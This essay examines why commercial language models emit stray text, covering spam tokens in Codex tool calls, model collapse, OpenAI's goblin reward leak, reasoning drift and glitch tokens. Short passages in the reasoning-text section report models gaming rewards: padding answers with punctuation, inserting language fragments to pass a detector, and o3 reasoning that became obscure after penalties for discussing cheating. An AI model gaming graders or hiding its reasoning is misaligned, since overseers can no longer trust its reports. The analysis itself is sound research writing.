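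In January 2026, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported in *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?* that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, was putting Chinese gambling phrases in its messages and code. In the example posted, they appeared where the model was trying to edit a file. Other users of OpenAI's developer forum soon described similar output from GPT-5.3-Codex and the chat version of GPT-5.2. One recurring phrase was "win the lottery every day", the slogan that is a single token in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The fault nearly always appeared when the model was calling a tool, which involves writing a command for another program to carry out. In one case, the model stopped producing the phrases and instead repeated the tool's name until the user restarted the server. A later thread, *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*, describes the same fault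 in GPT-5.4.

The claim is meant to explain output like this, which is off-topic, sometimes incoherent, and produced by commercial models in ordinary use. The text is recognisably web spam. The models must have learned the phrases from data, but probably nobody planted gambling slogans to break a programming tool.

The newer models probably still have the polluted vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-5 and gpt-oss use it, but the evidence for later models is indirect. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reports a test by William Liu in which seven models, from GPT-5.5 to the three versions of GPT-6, divided each of 31 texts into the same number of tokens. Different vocabularies would be unlikely to match so often, but the models' vocabularies could still differ in Chinese entries that the texts didn't use. The test also didn't include GPT-5, so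 it doesn't show that OpenAI kept GPT-5's vocabulary for the later models. When Willison wrote, the company hadn't confirmed that GPT-6 uses it.

The vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Gpt-5.2 is not following the specified response format, and includes weird tokens*, a developer reports that GPT-5.2 added stray tokens after otherwise correct commands, and that GPT-4.1 never did. Both models should have the same vocabulary, so the cause must involve something else that changed between them, such as the training data, the behavior that post-training rewarded or the software that runs the model. Random sampling is also unlikely to be the cause, because the developer had set the temperature to 0.

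Only some of the stray tokens on the developer's list look like Chinese spam. The list includes gambling phrases, but also fragments of Armenian and Georgian, the Thai word for "thirty-one" and the programming phrase "declare function". A model is unlikely to have learned to associate all of these from Chinese gambling pages. The tokens may all have been rare in the model's training data, which would favour the under-trained explanation over the one based on neighbouring spam.

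Learned associations between neighbouring phrases could supply the next slogan once one had appeared, but something else had to produce the first. Zhang and colleagues put a polluted token in the question, whereas the user in *Is ChatGPT hacked?* found no Chinese in the instructions sent to the model, and the model had not searched the web. That user could no longer reproduce the fault after removing two settings that controlled tool calls, and another saw it only in long conversations. Both details suggest that the circumstances of the tool call matter. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes a bug that OpenAI had already found in how Codex restricts the choice of tokens, but nothing connects that bug to the gambling text. Support staff asked forum users for examples, but the threads contain no official explanation.

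Spam in the training data therefore probably explains why the stray text is about lotteries, but it may not explain why stray text appears at all. A model trained on cleaner data might have the same fault and produce stray text about something else.

### Model-written text and model collapse

Besides spam, web text contains more and more language model output, and future models will train on it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied the extreme case, where each model trains on the output of the one before. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises their finding, which researchers call model collapse, as the disappearance of rare events and a narrowing of the model's behaviour.

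Rare material disappears because every generation sees only a sample of the last. Suppose one page in a thousand is about lace-making, and the next model trains on a thousand pages that the current model has written. Even if the model writes about lace at exactly the right rate, the chance that none of the thousand pages mentions it is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

If that happens, the next model never learns about lace and can't pass it on. Common subjects last longer, but after enough generations they disappear in the same way.

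Sampling error alone would leave the last model repeating one readable page. But neural networks also make their own mistakes, and each new model learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were normal text. In Shumailov's best-known example, after nine generations, a small model continued a passage about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails, which is both off-topic and close to a loop. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) likewise describes the end state as uniform and often meaningless output. So training on model-written text can produce nonsense without anybody intending it, at least when that text completely replaces human text.

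The main reply is that developers don't throw away their old data. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) credits two groups, Gerstgrasser and colleagues and Kazdan and colleagues, with exploring this in 2024. They added model-written text to the original collection instead of replacing it. The lace example shows why that helps. Let $x$ be the true share of pages about lace and $N$ the number of pages in each batch. The first batch is human text, and each later one comes from a model trained on everything so far. The second batch makes up half of the pool, the third makes up a third, and so on, so the random error in each batch counts for less and less. The variance of the final share is therefore at most

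$$\frac{x(1-x)}{N}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \cdots\right) \approx 1.64 \times \frac{x(1-x)}{N}.$$

The first term is the error in the original human sample, and all the later generations together add only 64% to it. If each batch replaced the last, every generation would add an error of about the original size until either none or all of the pages were about the subject. This sum covers only sampling error in a very simple model, but it shows why keeping the original pages limits the error so much.

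By 2026, there is little disagreement that models collapse when trained only on model-written text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse in this case as inevitable, and says that accumulated real data can reduce it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) includes a proof that collapse follows when model-written text completely replaces real data, but says that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), which studies many models learning from one another, also finds that real data have a stabilising effect.

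The remaining dispute is partly about what counts as collapse, and the weaker forms described here don't imply gibberish. According to *Context Collapse*, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This doesn't contradict the 1% result, because a model can stop improving without getting worse from one generation to the next. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a definition in between, under which a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. *From Collapse to Improvement* also argues that accumulating data can't make models better over successive generations.

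*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model wrote the text, or has labels showing which outputs are good. A company collecting new web pages may not meet any of these conditions. But it still has its older pages, most of which date from before language models wrote much of the web.

Model collapse is a poor explanation for an occasional strange answer, such as when a model that otherwise writes good code inserts a lottery slogan into one command. Collapse would make the model worse on all subjects, starting with rare ones, and a developer comparing it with the previous model would probably notice.

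### Junk text, and common facts that crowd out rare ones

In October 2025, Shuo Xing, Junyuan Hong and colleagues tested the effect of more ordinary junk than spam slogans or model-written text in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* They continued pretraining four models on posts from X (formerly Twitter), comparing junk posts with better ones while keeping the amount of text and the training procedure the same. One of their two definitions of junk was short posts that had attracted a lot of attention. As the share of these posts rose from 0 to 100%, the score on a set of science questions fell from 74.9 to 57.2, and the score on a test of finding the most common words in a long text fell from 84.4 to 52.3. Further training on clean text and example answers repaired only part of the damage.

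Because the control group received the same amount of training, this experiment is better evidence of cause than anything available for polluted tokens. But the damage was mostly wrong answers in readable English rather than incoherence, because the models tended to cut their reasoning short or skip it. Training only on viral posts is also far worse than anything a developer would choose.

A model can learn misleading associations even when every page is accurate. Suppose a thousand pages discuss famous physicists and ten discuss famous physicists from Malta. A model asked for a Maltese physicist may name a famous one from somewhere else, because "famous physicist" is strongly associated with a few names and "Maltese" is too rare to outweigh that. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, a February 2025 paper by Yuji Zhang, Sha Li and colleagues, calls this "knowledge overshadowing" and reports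 that the error rate rises roughly in line with the logarithm of how much more common the dominant fact is. Going from ten times as common to a hundred times therefore adds about as many errors as going from a hundred to a thousand. Larger models made more of these errors. Removing spam wouldn't help because there are no bad pages to remove, and a perplexity filter would miss the false answers because they are fluent and on topic.

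## How reward spreads a skewed association

A model can pick up a skewed association without any bad documents in its training data. Reinforcement learning makes whatever gets high grades more probable, so if the grades slightly favour something users don't want, the model learns to produce more of it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such case in unusual detail, in which the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

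### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins suggested checking for those words too. After GPT-5.1's release, ChatGPT mentioned goblins 175% more often and gremlins 52% more often. The increase did not seem especially alarming at the time. The habit is probably older than GPT-5.1, since Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that by April 2026 some users had noticed it for at least a year.

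The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, in March 2026. This time, OpenAI found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality setting called "Nerdy", which instructs the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response was

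$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78.$$

On average, Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This difference alone doesn't show that training was the cause, because an instruction to be playful could produce goblins by itself, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask it different questions.

OpenAI's staff used Codex to audit attempts that GPT models wrote during reinforcement learning, comparing attempts at the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, it tended to give higher scores to attempts that contained either word. Nobody had intended this, although a dishonest rater could create the same bonus on purpose.

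### How a small bonus multiplies a rare word

Developers often restrain reinforcement learning so that the model doesn't move too far from its starting point. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a constant $b$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to an answer $y$, and let $R(y)$ be that answer's reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a proof that the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

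$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/b},$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a standard result, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) credits to a 2018 work by Levine.

Suppose answers that mention a goblin earn an extra reward $d$ and otherwise score like the rest. Each of them gains the same additional factor, $e^{d/b}$. Dividing the total probability of the goblin answers by that of the others gives the odds of a goblin, and $Z$ cancels:

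$$\text{odds after training} = e^{d/b} \times \text{odds before training}.$$

For a rare word, odds and probability are almost the same. A rise of 175% multiplies mentions by 2.75, so $d/b = \log 2.75 \approx 1.01$, and a bonus about as large as $b$ would be enough. This is an illustration, not OpenAI's estimate. OpenAI hasn't given the size of the bonus or said whether it used this kind of restraint, and the 175% compares ChatGPT before and after a launch, not one model before and after training.

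The same bonus has very different effects on rare and common features:

| Bonus ($d/b$) | Odds multiplied by | A word in 1 of 10,000 answers rises to | A style in 50% of answers rises to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 62% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in 10,000 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 in 10,000 | 88% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 54 in 10,000 | 98% |

Reward multiplies the probability that the model already gives a word, so a word that starts at zero stays at zero however large the bonus. Planted documents can teach a model a continuation it would never have produced, but reward can only reinforce what appears in the model's own attempts. Reward is therefore an unlikely source of gibberish under ordinary conditions, because a healthy model almost never writes random characters.

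Real training may not reach the formula's result. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when $b$ is small, training will tend to concentrate a model on a few high-scoring outputs, because a network can more easily learn to repeat one good answer than to keep the starting model's variety in the right proportions. A verbal tic could therefore grow well beyond $e^{d/b}$ when restraint is weak.

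### Why the goblins appeared without the Nerdy setting

The formula applies to each prompt separately. If the goblin bonus existed only for prompts with the Nerdy instruction, ideal training would change only the responses to those prompts. But OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the instruction as in samples with it.

A network can't adjust its response to each prompt separately, because all prompts share its parameters. At each step, the network computes a score for every token, and a token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. A simple way for training to produce more goblins is to raise the score for "goblin" by about the same amount in every context. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If 1 in 100 Nerdy answers and 1 in 10,000 other answers mentioned a goblin, the rates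 would rise to about 2.7 in 100 and 2.7 in 10,000, so Nerdy answers would still mention goblins about 100 times as often. This explanation fits OpenAI's observations, but the company hasn't shown that it is what happened inside the models.

Unless another reward penalises mentions of goblins in ordinary answers, nothing lowers the score again. A model could in principle learn to mention goblins only when given the Nerdy instruction, much as a backdoored model responds only to its trigger. Souly and colleagues' language-switching models became more precise in this way after further training, but that training used clean text, which corrected the mistaken switches.

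*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a more controlled example of a habit spreading. The researchers split easy science questions into two sets and fine-tuned a model to answer set A and refuse set B when it reasoned in English, and to do the opposite when it reasoned in Chinese. When the model could choose the language, it reasoned in Chinese about 40% of the time on both sets. The researchers then rewarded it on set B only, without directly rewarding either language, and Chinese reasoning became more common on both sets. A reward for answering set B favours Chinese reasoning, but Chinese reasoning leads to refusals on set A, so the spread could make the model worse on questions that weren't part of the rewarded training. However, the researchers created the link between language and refusal themselves, so the experiment doesn't show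 how often ordinary training has this effect.

### From the model's answers back into its training data

Besides shared parameters, training data may also spread the association. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If the reward has made goblins more common in those answers, fine-tuning teaches the next version to mention goblins even where no reward favours doing so. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

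This reuse can compound the effect of the bonus. If a new model reproduced the word at its raised rate, the next round of reinforcement learning would start from that rate, and the same bonus would multiply it again. With $d/b = 1$, a word that starts in 1 of every 10,000 answers would appear in about 2.7 after one round, 7.4 after two, and 20 after three. Rare material tends to disappear in model collapse, but a reward that selects for a rare word can make it spread.

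GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the instruction. It's less clear whether the fine-tuning examples were responsible, because OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause and may still have been using the faulty reward.

### Gaps in OpenAI's account

The account comes from OpenAI, which trained the models, and outsiders can't check it against the training data. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the bonus. Answers that mentioned goblins may also have been livelier in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the liveliness. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again. The habit would spread in much the same way in either case, because training reinforces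 the whole answer, including words that didn't contribute to its score.

The creatures became less common in one version of GPT-5.4 after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, but this is weak evidence about the reward's effect. If the personality produced two-thirds of the mentions, retiring it would remove most of them even if the model itself didn't change. Measuring the reward's effect would require a second model trained the same way without the Nerdy reward, and that evidence is missing.

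In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained two small models to write lists of invented words or numbers, using scores from a judge. The judge was a copy of the same model that had been instructed or fine-tuned to love one animal, such as elephants. In a paired run, the judge loved a different animal. The rules kept animal names out of the lists, but in 17 of 46 valid set-ups, the trained model's preference shifted reliably towards its judge's animal. With invented words, the judges gave higher scores to strings that shared letters with the animal's name. In the two set-ups where the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' scores, the shift disappeared.

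So scores alone can pass on a preference that nobody can see in the text. But the shifts were tiny. A shift of 0.035 on the researchers' scale, within the range they found, changes the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several successful set-ups the animal the model actually named hardly changed. Judges from another model family had no detectable effect. The goblin bonus was probably much easier to learn, because the high-scoring answers contained the word itself.

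Even if OpenAI is right about the cause, the outputs were fluent and at most slightly off-topic. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one user's example, "because ovens are filthy little goblins", which is odd but still about ovens. The closest thing to a failed answer is in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, which reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 for a unicorn made of text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin, though a single bad drawing could have other explanations.

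Some similar habits have no known cause. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview brought up the cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy. When users asked about him, it wrote things like "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." Either a reward or the pretraining text could have produced this habit, and Anthropic doesn't say which.

### Whether the fix was superficial

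OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered out training examples containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction telling Codex never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo points out that the instruction appeared twice.

*The goblins are the paperclips*, an essay comparing the episode to older warnings about machines that pursue a badly chosen goal, dismisses the fix as asking the model nicely. That is a fair description of the fix for GPT-5.5. The model evidently still had the habit, because OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction for anyone who wants the creatures back. The criticism is less fair to the other changes, which address the cause if OpenAI has identified it correctly. But a filter for creature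 words catches only tics that somebody has already noticed, and OpenAI's account includes no measurements from a model trained entirely after the changes.

The essay's better point is that goblins were easy to find because anyone can search for a noun. A reward might instead change how often a model uses a tool or how it formats its answers, which would be harder to notice. The essay also claims that such leaks are probably much more common than the visible cases. This is plausible, but the essay gives no count to support it.

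### Mixed languages and nonsense in reasoning text

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. During reinforcement learning, the reward often depends only on the final answer, so the wording of the reasoning can drift as long as the answers stay correct. Incoherence is more likely to appear in this reasoning than in a conversation about an everyday topic.

The most common drift is a change of language. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained R1-Zero without a reward for keeping to one language, and the model mixed languages in its reasoning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that DeepSeek added such a reward for the later R1. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages more on harder tasks, and most often when the question is in neither English nor Chinese.

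Reward seems to matter, because imitation has the opposite effect. In *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning in Chinese or German kept to those languages 0.0% of the time, while a model trained on Chinese example answers kept to Chinese 99.7% of the time. Adding a reward for language consistency raised the German model to 99.9%, but its accuracy dropped to 52.0%. Switching languages may therefore help the model reach the right answer. The text looks strange to the user, but someone who reads both languages may be able to follow it.

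Rewarding the right language can also backfire. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model that had to satisfy both a crude language detector and a judge of its reasoning. The model apparently learned to reason in English and Chinese while inserting enough of the required language to pass the detector. In the printed example, Thai fragments, Chinese characters and broken formulas run together, and one garbled line appears twice. The reward is a likely cause of this incoherence, although the example comes from an experimental method, not a commercial assistant.

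*Exploring reinforcement learning effects on chain of thought* reports more direct experiments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers raised the sampler's temperature to 1.5 during training, which put more unlikely tokens into the model's attempts, and added a small reward for unpredictability. If an attempt with stray tokens still ends in the right answer, training reinforces those tokens too. In several runs on school mathematics problems, the models wrote more and more nonsense while their accuracy held steady or improved. The same irrelevant words, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", appeared in many independent runs. The models wrote little or no nonsense when the temperature was 1.3 or when there was no extra reward.

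In a longer run on about 64,000 problems, the model kept writing some nonsense after the researchers returned the sampling temperature to 1, because training had made the nonsense part of the model's own probabilities. The reasoning between the stray tokens remained readable, and the nonsense didn't seem to help with the answers.

The researchers also tried a negative value of $b$, which rewards a model for moving away from its starting probabilities. The model often solved the problem in clear prose and then added hundreds of repeated punctuation marks, which increased this reward without risking the correct answer. Few developers would choose such a reward, so this is evidence that reinforcement learning can create incoherence, but not that it commonly does.

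The cause is harder to find in models that people actually use. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* quotes a nonsensical line from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3: "they soared parted illusions overshadow marinade illusions". The post argues that o3's language became obscure because OpenAI penalised it for reasoning openly about cheating. A reply calls this implausible and cites Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who has seen o3's reasoning from several stages of training. He thinks supervised fine-tuning is the most likely cause, but neither the post nor the reply includes a test of its explanation.

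Another fault, known as "answer thrashing", may involve a reward for wrong answers. *Claude Opus 4.6 is driven* quotes the model's own description of computing the correct answer, only for a memorised wrong one to override it. A mistake in an answer key could teach a model to do this, because the grading program would reward the wrong answer, but the quotation gives no source for the memorised answer. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports the fault in about 0.01% of transcripts.

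Gibberish from a model trained by reinforcement learning doesn't always come from its training. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a test of 300 answers from DeepSeek's R1, run by the hosting company Novita. Another model rated how hard the reasoning was to read, and the average was about 2.3, with no answer above 5. In an earlier run of the same questions through another company, Targon, the average was 4.3 and some of the reasoning was complete gibberish. Both companies were supposedly running the same trained model, so the reward used in training can't explain the difference.

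## Unfamiliar input as the explanation

A model can also give a strange answer because it saw too little text like the input during training, even if nothing was wrong with the data it did see or with its reward. Deleting every spam page and planted file would not fix this, because the problem is missing documents.

If skewed training data causes the failures, a model should fail on inputs that resemble its training text, because it learned the wrong continuation from that text. If unfamiliar input causes them, the model should handle those inputs well and fail on inputs unlike its training text.

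### Covariate shift, concept shift and corrupted data

Let $x$ be the text a model is given and $y$ the continuation a user would want. Distribution shift is a difference between training and use in either $p(x)$, how common an input is, or $p(y\mid x)$, the probability that a given continuation is the one the user would want.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers don't:

$$p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{use}}(x), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x) = p_{\text{use}}(y\mid x).$$

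If somebody asks a model trained mostly on English how long to boil an egg, but asks in Maltese, the wording is unfamiliar even though the correct answer is the same as in English.

In concept shift, the right answer itself changes:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x) \neq p_{\text{use}}(y\mid x).$$

The unfamiliar-input explanation is mainly about covariate shift, where the inputs differ from those in the training data. Concept shift, where the correct answer to the same input changes, is a poor explanation for gibberish. For example, a model trained before an election will probably answer "Who is the mayor?" with the old mayor's name, but in a coherent sentence.

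Covariate shift would be harmless if the model had learned the right answer to every possible input. But training gives each input a weight that depends on how often it occurs. If $e(x)$ is the model's error rate on input $x$, training works on the first of these sums, while users experience the second:

$$\sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,e(x), \qquad \sum_x p_{\text{use}}(x)\,e(x).$$

Suppose a model gets 1% of familiar inputs wrong and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If one training input in a thousand is unfamiliar, the model's error rate on the training data is about 1.1%, and the developer sees little to fix. If a tenth of users' inputs are unfamiliar, its error rate on those users' inputs is 6.9%.

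Poisoning and other skewed data instead corrupt the $p(y\mid x)$ that the model learns. The input may be familiar, and further training on the same data only brings the model closer to the corrupted distribution. Formally, this is the same inequality as in concept shift, but corrupted data, such as a recipe that calls for two cups of casino, were never correct, while data from before an election once were.

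### Ninety adverts, or two documents

Suppose phrase A appears in 100 training documents, and an advert follows it in 90 of them. Phrase B appears in only 2 documents, both of them good. A neural network doesn't keep counts, but a simple formula can imitate how it borrows from similar contexts. If a phrase occurs $n$ times and a certain continuation follows it $k$ times, let the model's probability for that continuation be

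$$\frac{k + mg}{n + m},$$

where $g$ is how often the continuation follows similar phrases, and $m$ is the number of documents that this borrowed evidence is worth. Here $m$ is 20, and adverts follow similar phrases 1% of the time. To keep the example simple, the right continuation never follows similar phrases. All these numbers are invented.

| | Phrase A | Phrase B |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with the right continuation | 10 | 2 |
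| Documents with an advert | 90 | 0 |
| Probability of the right continuation | 8% | 9% |
| Probability of an advert | 75% | 1% |
| Probability of something borrowed from similar phrases | 17% | 90% |
| Right continuation after deleting the 90 adverts | 33% | 9% |
| Right continuation after adding 98 good documents for each phrase | 50% | 83% |

The model is about equally unlikely to continue either phrase correctly, but it mostly produces adverts after phrase A, while after phrase B it produces text that may read well but be off-topic because it would suit some other phrase.

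The repairs differ too. Deleting the adverts makes the right continuation of phrase A four times as likely, but phrase B has nothing to delete. Adding good documents nearly fixes phrase B, but phrase A still leads to an advert 41% of the time. Deleting the adverts also leaves phrase A with only ten documents, so it is no longer skewed but is now fairly unfamiliar.

### SolidGoldMagikarp

The clearest evidence that unfamiliarity can cause strange output comes from under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens, which are entries in a model's vocabulary that rarely or never appeared in its training data. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe finding them by accident. A model converts each token it reads into a list of numbers, called an input vector, and related tokens tend to have similar vectors. When they sorted the tokens of OpenAI's GPT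 models into groups, the same odd strings kept appearing near the centres of groups they didn't belong to. One was " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. ChatGPT could not repeat it and wrote "distribute" instead.

They then asked an older model, a version of GPT-3, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It repeated the vast majority correctly. After a second round of tests with ChatGPT, 374 problem tokens remained, and the researchers classed about 133 of them as "truly weird". Some replies to this ordinary request were evasive, such as "I can't hear you." Others were off-topic, including insults and unrelated words, and one was an incoherent run of single letters that fell into a loop.

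Rumbelow and Watkins offered a partial explanation. Many of the strings looked like fragments of online shop pages, Reddit threads and computer-game logs. OpenAI had apparently included such pages in the text it used to build the vocabulary, then trained the models on more carefully selected text. The strings were common enough to become tokens, but the models had hardly any chance to learn what to do with them. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, and they couldn't give a good argument for why such tokens would lie near the centre of the others.

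### How to find an under-trained token

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned this explanation into a detection method. Many training procedures shrink the parameters slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. Apart from that, a token's input vector usually changes only when the token appears in the training text. If each step removes a fraction $\epsilon$ of the vector, then after $T$ steps without the token, the vector has shrunk to

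$$(1-\epsilon)^T$$

of its original length. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$ and 500,000 steps, less than 1% is left. An unusually short input vector is therefore a sign that the token was rare.

Some models use the same numbers for reading and writing tokens, and these need a different test. Each training step lowers the score of tokens that didn't come next, so a token that never appears is only ever pushed down. All the absent tokens get nearly the same push, and their rows in the model's last layer end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo took the average row $u$ of some entries they knew to be unused and compared it with each token's row $r$:

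$$C = 1 - \frac{r \cdot u}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

A value near zero means that the token's row points the same way as the unused ones.

The researchers then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make almost any normal token very likely to come next. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. In OLMo, a model whose training data are public, the warning signs closely tracked how often each token appeared in that data. Testing only the suspicious 2% missed few tokens, confirming 175 compared with 191 when the researchers tested nearly the whole vocabulary.

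The mismatch explanation also predicts that the same vocabulary will cause more trouble in a model trained on different text. Land and Bartolo could make this comparison because several developers had borrowed existing vocabularies.

| Vocabulary | Model | Confirmed tokens, out of about 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | 200 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
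| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 |

GPT-NeoX was trained on the same collection of text that its vocabulary was built from, and it had very few under-trained tokens. OLMo used the same vocabulary but was trained on other text, and it had many more. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" tested as normal in GPT-2 but not in GPT-J or Phi-2, so the string itself can't be the problem. These models also differ in size and design, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but the pattern is hard to explain without a mismatch between the vocabulary and the training text.

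A single document can be enough to create such a token. Land and Bartolo traced several odd tokens in StarCoder2, a programming model, to one file of word-game solutions sorted by Swiss German dialect. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports that 44% of the under-trained tokens in the same model family come from variable names and their parts. It argues that developers could prevent them by stopping large code repositories from dominating the vocabulary.

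### Glitch tokens in newer models

Models newer than GPT-3 have the problem too. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, asked DeepSeek-V3 to repeat "ennettuna" and got "abcabcabcabc". But recent counts of glitch tokens use much looser criteria than Land and Bartolo's. Fan and colleagues found 4,743 in the chat version of Llama-2-7B, while Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20 in Llama-2-7B. Fan and colleagues counted any token that the model failed to repeat correctly in a single answer, and a model can fail to do so for reasons other than the token's rarity.

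*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses a still broader test, which counts a token as a glitch if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters. In each of the ten models tested, 12% to 20% of the vocabulary fails. Spelling and counting characters are hard for language models anyway, because they process tokens rather than individual letters. If only failures to repeat are included, the range falls to about 7% to 10%, still far above Land and Bartolo's typical 0.1% to 1%. Tang and colleagues also say the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite a bug report on OpenAI's forum and a LessWrong post rather than their own tests.

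Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that leave a model as uncertain as possible about what comes next. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when every possible next token is equally likely:

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

High entropy doesn't prove that a token is unfamiliar. A model poisoned with random characters should also have high entropy after its trigger, because training pushed it to spread probability evenly across many possible next tokens. A phrase that nearly always leads to the same advert should have low entropy, so entropy can distinguish unfamiliar input from that kind of skew but not from planted gibberish.

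### Repairs that test the explanation

If too little training causes the fault, more training should repair it. Fan and colleagues wrote correct answers for the glitch tokens they had found, then trained small add-on modules on those answers. The modules are active only when the input contains one of those tokens. This repaired an average of 86.88% of the tokens across five models. But the training examples used the same prompts that had identified the tokens, so the models may have learned to repeat the strings without learning how to use them. Tang and colleagues ran the method on the ten models in their own study and repaired an average of 70.73% of the tokens.

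Fan and colleagues also found 2,539 glitch tokens in one version of Mistral-7B and 1,020 in a later one. They attribute the drop to more training data, but they didn't test this, and the versions may differ in other ways.

Tang and colleagues' own repair is better evidence of the cause because it changes neither the data nor the model. They replace each glitch token with other tokens that spell exactly the same characters. In their example, one model described a fort-building game when asked about "fortawesome", which is a single token, but correctly described a library of icons when the user typed "fort awesome". The model also answered correctly without the extra space when the single token was divided into more familiar pieces. This kind of test could settle whether polluted tokens fail because of how the vocabulary divides the text.

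Across ten models, the replacements repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens. The model and the text stayed the same, so for those tokens the fault must lie in the token rather than in a lack of information about the string. But the researchers chose each replacement from up to eight candidates because it did well on similar tests. Splitting a token into the two parts it was built from repaired only 38% to 44% in the three models tested, so some of the success may come from searching for a split that happens to work.

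Removing glitch tokens from the vocabulary can make the problem worse. In Qwen3.8-27B, the glitch token "rastructure" is also used to build "Infrastructure", which works normally. Deleting the rule that creates "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure". When Tang and colleagues deleted all such rules at once, the share of glitch tokens rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

### Too much spam or too little

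Under-representation and over-representation in training data usually have opposite effects. If a token rarely appeared in training, the numbers that represent it are poorly trained, and the model has difficulty recognising or repeating it. The model should easily copy a token that appeared thousands of times on spam pages, because that token's numbers are well trained, but it may continue with more spam.

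Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often failed to repeat the polluted Chinese tokens in its vocabulary, which suggests it had too little training on them. They also found that one spam phrase tended to bring up others, which suggests the model had learned to associate them. Land and Bartolo list one of the lottery phrases among GPT-4o's under-trained tokens, but they couldn't examine the model's parameters and relied on how it answered prompts.

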